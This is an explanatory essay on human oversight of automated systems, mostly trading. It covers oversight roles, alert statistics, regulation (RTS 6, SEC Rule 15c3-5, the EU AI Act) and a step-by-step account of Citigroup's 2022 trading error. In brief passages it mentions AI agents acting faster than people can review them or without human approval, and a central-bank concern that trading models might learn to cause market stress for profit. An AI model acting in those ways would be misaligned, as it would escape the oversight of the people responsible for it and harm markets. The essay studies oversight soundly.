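# Human Monitoring of Automated Trading and Other Autonomous Systems

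## What it means to put a person over an automated system

Human monitoring of an automated system means assigning a person to approve what a machine does, watch it run, stop it, or check its work afterwards. Chemical plants, airliners, self-driving cars and weapons all have people in such roles, and lawmakers increasingly require them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term human oversight for all the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, override or intervene in what an automated system does. They also warn that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. How reliable it is depends on the details of the arrangement, which are easy to study in financial trading because machines there act quickly and each order leaves a record.

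Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention.

### One order, from the trader to the exchange

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to sell 500,000 shares in a company by the end of the day. At $20 a share, the order's notional value (the total market value of the securities it covers) is $10 million. Selling all the shares at once would probably push the price down, so a trader at the broker follows the ordinary process of entering the order into a trading system and picking an algorithm that will sell the shares in small pieces.

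A pre-trade control is an automatic check on an order before it reaches the market. The firm's software compares the order's size, price and notional value with preset limits. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block warns the trader and holds the order until the trader overrides the block or withdraws the order. Unlike a hard block, a soft block depends on the trader paying attention and reading the warning correctly.

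The algorithm then splits the order into, say, 2,000 smaller orders of 250 shares and sends them to the exchange over six hours, or about one every eleven seconds. The exchange's computers match each order with a buyer and report the trade back. Meanwhile, staff at the broker carry out real-time monitoring, which means watching live trading, with the help of alerts, for signs that an algorithm is going wrong. If it is, they can pause it or use a kill switch, a control that cancels all or selected outstanding orders at once. Cancelling does not undo sales already made. The exchange also has a circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. After the market closes, other staff can use the records to compare what the fund asked for with what the algorithm did, and investigate anything odd.

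### Where the person can stand

A person can oversee a trading algorithm before an order goes out, while the algorithm trades, or after the trading is over. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In *after-the-fact review*, a person examines actions or records once the system has acted.

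Some people use "human in the loop" more broadly. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, apply it to any active participation, including giving feedback and labelling data. The narrower sense is more useful for setting up monitoring because it specifies when the person acts and what happens if they do nothing. Inaction stops the order when the person is in the loop and lets it go ahead when the person is on the loop.

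Whether a system has a human in the loop also depends on the action in question. The trader in the example approved the sale of 500,000 shares, so a human was in the loop for that decision, but nobody approved the 2,000 smaller orders. A person might just be able to approve one order every eleven seconds, but a desk that runs 200 such sales at once sends more than 18 small orders a second, which is too many to approve individually. The broker can still put a person on the loop for those orders, or have someone review them in the evening. Most real arrangements combine these positions, so outsiders learn little from a firm's claim to have "a human in the loop" unless the firm also says which decisions the human approves.

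### Four outcomes of any check

A check on a single order, whether by a person or a machine, has four possible outcomes. It can flag a faulty order (a hit), let a faulty order through (a miss), flag a sound order (a false alarm), or let a sound order through (a correct pass). The table gives invented counts for a soft block that screens 10,000 orders, 20 of which are faulty.

| | Check flags the order | Check lets the order through |
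|---|---|---|
| **Faulty order (20)** | 16 hits | 4 misses |
| **Sound order (9,980)** | 499 false alarms | 9,481 correct passes |

The *hit rate* is the share of real faults that the check detects, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound actions that it wrongly flags, here 499 out of 9,980, or 5%. Because faults are so rare, even a small false alarm rate produces far more false warnings than real ones. The trader has to answer 515 warnings, of which only 16, about one in 32, point to a real mistake.

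Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. A check that never flagged anything would be correct on 9,980 of 10,000 orders, an accuracy of 99.8%, but would catch no faults.

The trader who reads the warnings is a second check, and can also miss faults. If the software flags 16 of 20 faulty orders, its hit rate is 80%, but if the trader then withdraws only half of those 16, the firm stops 8 of the 20 and the combined hit rate is 40%. Tightening the software's limits might raise its hit rate, but it would normally also add false alarms, and a trader with more false alarms to dismiss may read each warning less carefully.

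### From operator to supervisor

Before algorithms, a trader would have sold the 500,000 shares by hand, judging the market from one sale to the next. The trader now gives instructions to a machine and watches it carry them out. Engineers call this supervisory control. The machine runs by itself for limited periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally takes the controls or gives it new instructions. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) likewise describes automation as shifting people from direct operators to supervisors rather than replacing them.

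Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Undersea work made it easy to see how automation changed the operator's role. With one experimental arm of the period, an operator could record a string of commands for taking a nut off a bolt, start the sequence and watch, ready to press a stop button or pull on the control stick if something went wrong. The operator still had plenty to do, but the work was now mostly planning, instructing, watching and occasionally intervening, rather than turning the nut.

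Sheridan and Verplank also proposed what engineers now call levels of automation. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they did so to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Later writers usually summarise the scale in ten steps. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At levels 8 to 10 it informs the person only on request, only if its program selects the event for reporting, or not at all.

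"Human in the loop", in the narrow sense, corresponds to level 5. A veto window puts the person on the loop, with a short time to stop each action before it happens. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of each action only after the computer has taken it, if at all, and can only halt further actions or review past ones.

The scale is useful for describing who does what, but it doesn't show whether the person can do their part. Level 6 includes both a two-second veto window and a two-hour one. Critics complained that the levels gave no guidance on how to design a system, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that they were not originally intended for that. A designer who has picked a level still has to find out whether a person can perform the role it assigns, and two older texts give reasons to doubt it.

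### Wiener: the machine may be too fast

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised the problem of speed well before computers traded shares. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the belief, common at the time, that a person could step in and change a machine's course at any time because nothing comes out of a machine that a person has not put in.

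Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy from the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people might, in principle, come to understand everything such a machine does, but he argued that they might not understand it in time. A machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it did so, and by then criticism is too late to change the outcome. He compared this to driving, where the car may hit the wall before the driver has seen the danger and reacted.

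A better brake would not necessarily solve the problem. Wiener argued that human action depends on feedback, so a person needs both the means to change the machine's course and the information to know when to use it. He compared lacking that information to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but patients cannot feel the position of their limbs, and so cannot stand. A supervisor with a working kill switch but no timely picture of what the algorithm is doing is in much the same condition.

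The argument also applies to slower machines. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The bottles pile up slowly, but he learns of the problem even more slowly. The important factor is the gap between how fast damage builds up and how fast a person can find out, decide and act.

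When a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, Wiener advised making very sure, before starting it, that the purpose built into it is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". For a broker, this shifts the human work to before trading starts, when people test the algorithm and set its limits.

Wiener reasoned from game-playing programs, analogies and fables, without measurements, and he mostly wrote that control "may" fail. His text shows what one would have to measure to find out whether people are too slow for a particular system, but it does not establish that they are. The answer can differ between two parts of the same trading desk.

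### Bainbridge: the hardest part of the job, without the practice

Overseeing an automated system can be difficult even when it runs slowly enough for a person to step in, as plant in the process industries often does. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied operators in these industries, argued that automation can leave them with a job they are badly placed to do.

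She argues that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation, but can only automate the tasks they know how to automate. Operators get the rest, often an arbitrary collection of tasks. Usually this means monitoring the automatic system, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it does not work.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, but that skill fades without use. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift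 to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over in a hurry lacks that current picture and has to act on very little information. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the task requires more skill than usual.

Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had gained from earlier manual work. The next generation of operators would not have that experience. She therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

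Watching an automated system is hard because attention fades when very little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments that put the limit at about half an hour. A more serious problem is that the person watching is poorly placed to judge the computer's decisions. A firm often installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. A person then cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only ask whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to assess them. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

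In her account, people can still serve as a safeguard by shutting a process down manually, if it can safely run for several minutes while the operator finds out what is wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

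The loss of manual skill probably matters less on a trading desk than in a chemical plant, because pressing a kill switch takes little skill. The loss of knowledge matters more, because a trader needs to know what the client wanted and what is normal for that share on that day to tell a large but intended sale from a typing error. A person who has only ever watched algorithms trade may have a weaker sense of both.

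Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, such as placing orders or running code. The person who approves an agent's steps often has to judge each one as an expert would, but the agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can properly review them. Their position paper draws on research into older forms of automation, early studies of people who work with AI, and users' own accounts, so the argument is plausible for agents but less settled than it is for process plants.

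### Four questions for any arrangement

Liu and Xu argue that "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, requires people to understand how a system reaches its decisions and to have effective ways to intervene. These requirements, together with Wiener's and Bainbridge's doubts, give four questions to ask of any proposal to have a person oversee a machine. If the answer to any of them is no, the arrangement fails.

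A person overseeing an automated system needs enough time to act, and must be able to notice a problem, judge it and stop it. When an algorithm is selling 500,000 shares, whether there is enough time depends on how many it can sell between the first sign of trouble and someone's response. That sign may be one warning among 515, or it may come in the fifth quiet hour of a shift. The trader must know enough about the client, the share and the algorithm to tell a fault from an unusual but correct order, and must be willing to report a fault even when the software shows nothing wrong. The trader also needs a switch that works and the authority to use it without first finding a manager. An airline pilot cannot simply switch everything off, and has to keep the aircraft flying while working out what went wrong.

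## What rules and proposals ask the person to do

Financial regulators specify in some detail who must watch a trading algorithm and what that person must be able to do. The main EU text is Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018. Practitioners call it RTS 6, its name as a draft technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and markets. The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

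### The duties in RTS 6

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), the text of RTS 6 as the Commission adopted it, requires someone designated by senior management to authorise each new algorithm, and each substantial update, before the firm uses it. It does not require anyone to approve individual orders. Authorising the algorithm before use is close to Wiener's advice to settle a fast machine's purpose before starting it.

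Article 2 requires compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. They must also be able at any time to use the kill switch themselves or reach someone who can. Article 3 requires risk and compliance staff to have the skills to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders.

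Article 16 covers live trading. Its UK version, *Real-time monitoring*, requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading, including its clients' trading, during the hours it sends orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it, and so must either the risk management function or an independent risk control function. "Independent" means the second watcher does not report to the trader and can challenge them. An outside contractor can fill this role. The trader probably knows best what the algorithm should be doing, but may be reluctant to stop a strategy that is making money.

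The firm's software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. Monitoring staff must respond "in a timely manner" and the firm must take remedial action as soon as possible, but neither has a fixed time limit. A desk that sends 18 small orders a second, as in the earlier example, could send 90 before the alert had to appear, and more while someone read it. Regulators and exchanges must also be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, so firms have to test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

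Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it connects to. The EU and UK rules call this "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Article 12 does not specify when someone should use the kill functionality, and Article 14 leaves that to a policy the firm writes.

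Article 15 requires a trading system to disable itself once an algorithm has repeated a strategy a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A kill switch, by contrast, stops trading only if someone activates it.

Article 9 requires the firm to assess its own algorithms, governance, continuity plans and overall compliance every year. The risk management function writes a report on the assessment, internal audit checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. As part of the assessment, Article 10 requires the firm to test whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest volume of trades of the previous six months.

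### The US rule on market access

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, and covers both manual and algorithmic orders. The broker must have controls that stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear to be duplicates, or appear to have the wrong price or size. With a narrow exception, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks so that a customer cannot loosen them.

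The rule relies mainly on automatic checks to stop bad orders, and it gives people fewer specific tasks than RTS 6 does. Surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must then certify that they comply. The rule doesn't specify who should watch live trading or how quickly an alert must appear, and it doesn't mention a kill switch.

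The chief executive's signature may give the chief executive a personal reason to ask whether the checks work and to pay for better ones over a period of months, but it does not help anyone notice a faulty order in real time.

### Approval does not take an order outside the rules

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a firm cannot avoid RTS 6 just by having a trader approve every order. MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading refers to "limited or no human intervention". Under ESMA's reading, trading is algorithmic if a computer has determined any parameter of the order other than where to send it, even if a trader authorises the order before it goes out.

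Under ESMA's reading, trading is algorithmic if a program fills in the quantity of an order, even if a trader has to click "approve". It is not algorithmic if the program only signals that a share looks cheap and the trader chooses how many to buy, when and at what price, then executes the order without an algorithm. The boundary falls roughly between level 4 (suggestion) and level 5 (action with approval) on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, so few trading firms are likely to fall outside the rules.

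This is a sensible boundary. If approval exempted an order, the cheapest way for a firm to comply would be to pay someone to click quickly, and it would avoid the duties to test its algorithms and monitor them live.

ESMA also says that a firm that buys or rents an algorithm from an outside supplier remains fully responsible for complying with RTS 6. The firm needs to understand the algorithm, have access to its testing records, and be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. If one firm generates orders by algorithm and another executes them by algorithm, both have duties. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must apply its own controls to their orders, even if the clients have controls of their own.

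Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but ESMA expects firms to cover it in the yearly self-assessment. ESMA reads Article 2 as implying that algorithms should be explainable, and expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It recommends that firms consider a new test whenever they retrain a machine learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It also recommends soft blocks alongside the compulsory hard blocks. ESMA's briefing is not binding, but ESMA encourages national regulators to use it in inspections.

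### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a broader duty of human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. ESMA's briefing confirms that AI-based trading is currently outside that class, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. The financial uses on the list include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance.

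Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
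- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The design must also help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or silence instead of checking for oneself. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

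These duties cover noticing, judging and stopping. They do not set a minimum time for a person to act, although Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and to suit the system's risks and autonomy. A provider could argue that a system with a stop button complies, but a critic could answer that the button is useless if the damage is done within two seconds.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

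### How firms comply

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, apply RTS 6 in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It read each firm's latest self-assessment and supporting documents, requested further data and met the firms. Self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018, but some firms had left out parts of RTS 6 altogether, including the training of compliance staff.

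Compliance staff varied widely in expertise. At some firms they knew the technology well and questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave in the market. At others they knew too little to challenge the traders effectively, or poorly understood the firm's own pre-trade controls. This is a version of Bainbridge's problem, in which a person is formally responsible for judging a system but lacks the knowledge to do it.

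All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and firms generally introduced algorithms slowly, using small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Testing before that stage was less consistent. Some firms ran simulations that were too simple or covered too few market conditions, and those that bought algorithms from outside relied on the vendor's simulations. Some also focused on whether an algorithm worked, and relied largely on post-trade surveillance to catch possible market abuse.

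Article 13 of RTS 6 requires firms to have surveillance software that searches orders and trades for signs of market manipulation and produces alerts by the following trading day. The FCA found that most firms had clear procedures for handling these alerts, but in some cases a few staff had to investigate a large volume of them. The FCA did not publish numbers for most of its findings, so "some firms" could mean two or six. It also didn't test how many real faults the staff caught.

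*Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, an earlier study from the University of Southampton, draws on interviews with 19 practitioners in 2021. Thirteen were senior staff at investment firms, three were regulators, and the others were specialists in surveillance or algorithmic trading. The interviewees generally understood RTS 6 and supported its aims, though some knew little about algorithms or coding. According to the study, the main threats to firms' controls are fatigue, complacency, cost pressure, overreliance on outside knowledge and generous risk limits. The interviewees came from the author's professional network, and people who volunteer to discuss compliance may work at better-run firms than average.

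The study also recounts research by Coombs (2016) on a German law that inspired much of RTS 6. Some small firms openly failed to comply because they did not understand algorithms they had bought from others, and firms interpreted the rules on labelling algorithms inconsistently. Even so, some of Coombs's interviewees thought the law had made the culture of high-speed trading firms more professional.

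These findings matter because regulators rely on firms' own managers and control staff to oversee algorithmic trading. The Southampton study points out that regulators lack the resources to scrutinise every firm's algorithms themselves. The yearly self-assessment is supposed to show regulators how firms carry out this oversight, but many practitioners told ESMA in an earlier consultation that vague guidance led to reports that varied and were of doubtful use to regulators. ESMA's 2026 briefing tells firms to explain, article by article, whether they comply with RTS 6.

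### AI agents that trade for retail customers

The rules so far assume that a professional firm runs or supervises the algorithm. In spring 2026, US brokers including Robinhood began letting ordinary customers connect AI agents to their accounts, which leaves much of the supervision to people with no training in it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees US brokers, had already discussed such agents in its 2026 oversight report. The report's new section on generative AI lists agents that act without human approval among the risks (FINRA, 2025). Other risks include reasoning that is hard to audit and a lack of specialist knowledge, according to AltsWire's *New FINRA Report Warns of Gen AI, Cyber Fraud and Vendor Risk*. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA recommended that brokers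 track what agents do, build in safeguards and decide where human oversight is needed. FINRA says in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that its observations create no new requirements and that existing rules still apply.

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, with 13 questions about these agents. They noted that brokers' disclosures describe the agents as tools that the broker does not control, supervise, monitor or audit. They asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any legal duties, and what liability the agent's developer has. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits, trade approval procedures and transaction logs, and whether similar agents might all make the same trades at once, which a customer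 could not prevent even by supervising their own account perfectly.

The members requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no public reply by 13 August and no plan for a rule on such trading in Atkins's July statement on the SEC's agenda. A private reply may exist. In February, Atkins had told senators that "people are still experimenting" with agents (FedScoop, *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing*). According to elmerdata.ai, he said in a May speech that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. The blog notes that this leaves unclear who deployed the tool when a broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects them.

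Rule 15c3-5 still requires whichever broker sends the agent's order to the exchange to screen it, but checks on credit, price and size cannot show whether the customer wanted the trade. If an agent misread an instruction and tried to buy $2,000 of the wrong share, the order would probably pass. Only the customer is likely to recognise that mistake, and a customer who learns of the trade from a notification can do so only after the agent has made it.

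International bodies and central banks have so far concentrated on the wider market. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that trading models might learn that market stress brings them profits, and act in ways that make such stress more likely. The committee mainly chose to monitor the risk rather than propose a new duty for traders. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together national market regulators, listed insufficient oversight and overreliance on technology among the risks in its consultation report *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), and left any new recommendations for a later stage.

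### Two objections to oversight duties

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring such oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, while others require that people keep discretion over the result or have meaningful input into it. Green also reviewed research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that they generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who has the final say, and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all.

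Green's argument depends on evidence that people oversee algorithms badly, and most of the examples involve judgements about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice. A trader who checks whether an order is ten times too large has an easier task than a judge who checks a prediction of future crime. RTS 6 also requires automatic limits and tests of the algorithm, so the trader is not the only safeguard. ESMA refuses to treat approval as an exemption, which removes one way a token human could legitimise a bad system. Green's objection is stronger against the retail products, where the customer's supposed supervision may be the main reason to think an agent's trades are acceptable.

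The second objection is that the person overseeing an automated system may be blamed when it fails, even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish makes this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

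One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the state of the plant and made it worse. They received much of the blame, although the design had given them misleading information. Elish's cases show that this can happen, but not how often. In trading, regulators can and do hold the firm responsible. UK regulators, for example, fined Citigroup over its 2022 trading error for failures in its systems and controls. A junior trader may still lose a job over an alert that arrived too late to be useful.

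Supporters of oversight duties can reply that removing the person would make matters worse. Somebody has to be able to halt the system when it does something its designers did not foresee, and to answer for it afterwards. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, argued in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that firms need accountable people to look at the models and their results, and that this matters more as systems become more autonomous. If nobody were named as responsible, the trader could blame the software, the software's supplier could blame the firm's settings, and nobody would have much reason to fix either.

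I think this reply works best for people who make decisions in advance, such as the manager who authorises an algorithm or the executive who decides how many staff will watch it, because they have time to investigate and the power to refuse. It works less well for the person watching the screen, who may have neither.

Green's remedy would help here. He would require an agency to show evidence that people can perform the oversight it plans before it relies on them. RTS 6 partly does this by requiring firms to evaluate their staff's skills regularly and test their systems under heavy load, but it does not require them to measure what share of faulty orders their monitors catch.

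## One trading error followed through every control: Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a London trader at the US bank Citigroup meant to sell US$58 million of shares but entered an order for US$444 billion. The bank's systems stopped most of it but sold US$1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. Two UK regulators investigated what each control and each person did. They published their accounts in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of large banks and investment firms. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings and settled with both regulators, so no tribunal tested their accounts.

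### 08:54: the wrong field

Citigroup had received a client's request to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks share prices worldwide. The deal would expose the bank to a fall in those prices, so the trader set out to offset part of the risk by selling a basket of European shares (one instruction covering many companies).

The trader was working from home on a UK bank holiday, according to Bloomberg Law's *The 15 Minutes on the Citi Trading Desk Behind Flash Crash* (2024). A tool for working out the contents of a basket was unavailable, so the trader used the order-entry system directly. That system accepts a basket's size as either a sum of money or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth US$7,684.40, so the basket came to about US$444 billion, spread over 349 companies in 13 countries. An early American Banker report, *Citigroup’s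 fat-finger trade seen costing bank more than $50 million*, attributed the error to an extra zero, which would have made the order only ten times too large.

The trader did check the size. One field on the screen normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on without looking at other fields that showed the correct total. This check could not reveal a typing mistake, because the figure was only the trader's own entry with a minus sign.

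### 08:56: 711 warnings in one box

The system then opened a box with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible. The trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read the rest. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard-block warnings among the 711. The others were soft, and most concerned individual orders worth more than US$50 million or larger than 30% of the company's average daily trading volume. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down, and chose to override.

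One of the soft blocks was meant to catch this kind of mistake by warning of any basket worth more than US$100 million. It triggered, but it relied on the same missing price data, so instead of a total the message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". (Wave notional is the bank's term for the total value of a basket.) The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see the message.

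Traders may have learned to treat the pop-up as routine. In November 2020, an order on the same desk went wrong after a trader closed the pop-up, which the trader indicated appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Still, the intended order averaged about US$166,000 per company, far below the US$50 million limit, so any warning about order size was a reason to stop.

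A final confirmation box showed that 291 orders were left and correctly gave their total value as about US$196 billion. This was more than 3,000 times the value the trader intended, but the trader clicked "OK".

### How much each layer stopped

Two hard blocks had removed 58 orders from the basket. One applied to any order above US$2 billion, and the other to any order for more than 200 million shares. The bank's algorithmic trading system rejected seven more orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday.

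The remaining orders went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day in line with the usual pattern of trading. It started at 08:56:40. While it traded, four automatic controls suspended 242 orders, some because the system was sending messages too fast and others because the share price had moved too far. The amounts below come from the FCA.

| Stage | Orders | Value (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | 444 billion |
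| Stopped by two hard blocks | 58 | 248 billion |
| Left after the confirmation box | 291 | 196 billion |
| Rejected by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | 7 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm | 284 | 189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | 163 billion |
| Still free to trade at cancellation | 42 | 24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | parts of 283 | 1.4 billion |

US$189 billion less US$163 billion is US$26 billion, which is US$1.4 billion more than the figure of US$24.6 billion. That difference equals the value of the shares sold, which probably explains it.

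Automatic controls therefore held back US$418 billion, about 94% of the basket. But the US$26 billion they let through was nearly 450 times the intended order. The bank sold only a small part of it because the algorithm was working through the orders slowly, as it would have done with a correct order. Monitoring staff also had the authority to release suspended orders back to the market.

An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Sweden's main index fell by as much as 8%, and the selloff briefly wiped out €300 billion of market value, according to Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. Prices then mostly recovered, but Citigroup lost US$48 million. The regulators say only that Citigroup's sales "coincided" with the falls. John Plassard, a director at the bank Mirabaud, told Bloomberg that the other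 algorithms and automatic sell orders set off by the mistake were more of a problem than the mistake was.

### The two teams that were watching

Besides the trader, two teams at Citigroup were supposed to watch these orders.

The Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored orders from the bank's own traders. It was short of staff, with one post vacant for a year despite efforts to fill it. Because of scheduled leave on 2 May, it handed over monitoring to the Electronic Execution desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order went out. That desk mainly looks after orders from outside clients.

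Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, the monitoring screen showed 284 information alerts, one for each order above US$25 million. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, staff could see that they all came from one desk and one trader. The covering desk escalated neither the alerts nor the suspensions that followed. As the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the fall, called other desks in the bank and searched newswires for a cause. They learned of Citigroup's part in the fall from a senior manager, after the trader had cancelled the order.

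The second team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, was meant to provide the independent monitoring that the rules require. It relied on a separate system that received only a selection of alerts, and that morning the system filtered out all but eight of the alerts from the faulty basket. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

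Each notice calls these eight alerts information alerts in one place and suspension alerts elsewhere. There were 284 information alerts. The system produced suspension alerts when orders exceeded a permitted message rate. Only the Prudential Regulation Authority gives a total for these, reporting that there were 234 and that the filter removed 226. That leaves eight, so the eight alerts were probably suspension alerts. On either count, the independent team received about 3% of the alerts.

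### 09:07: the trader notices

At 09:07 the trader opened the bank's risk system to check that a junior colleague had correctly booked the client's trade. The trader expected the bank to have a US$1.075 billion position that would gain if prices rose, but the system showed a US$800 million position that would gain if they fell. It was growing quickly and was mostly in European shares. The trader went back to the order-entry system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after sending it.

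This check worked because the risk system calculated the position from trades rather than from the number the trader had typed, and because the trader knew what the answer should be. It was also partly luck, since the trader was looking for a colleague's mistake. The trader had missed the error on the entry screen, in the warning box and in the confirmation box before catching it here, and the two monitoring teams did not stop any of the trading.

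They might have done so with a prompt phone call. The Prudential Regulation Authority says that if the covering desk had escalated the 284 alerts, the trader could have been told and the trade "immediately cancelled". The FCA says more cautiously that escalation "may" have led to an earlier cancellation, which I find more convincing. The trader took about three and a half minutes to cancel the order after opening the risk system, and the bank was selling an average of about US$100 million of shares a minute. A call at 08:57 could have prevented much of the selling, but perhaps not the sharpest part of the fall.

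### Why the layers failed together

Firms use several checks, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three checks each miss one fault in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand. At Citigroup the failures were related. The missing price feed undermined both the trader's check and the warning about the basket's total value. The same person answered every prompt before the order left, so a mistaken belief about its size could carry over from one screen to the next. The independent team emailed the desk that had already failed to escalate the alerts, so the team depended on the people it was supposed to back up.

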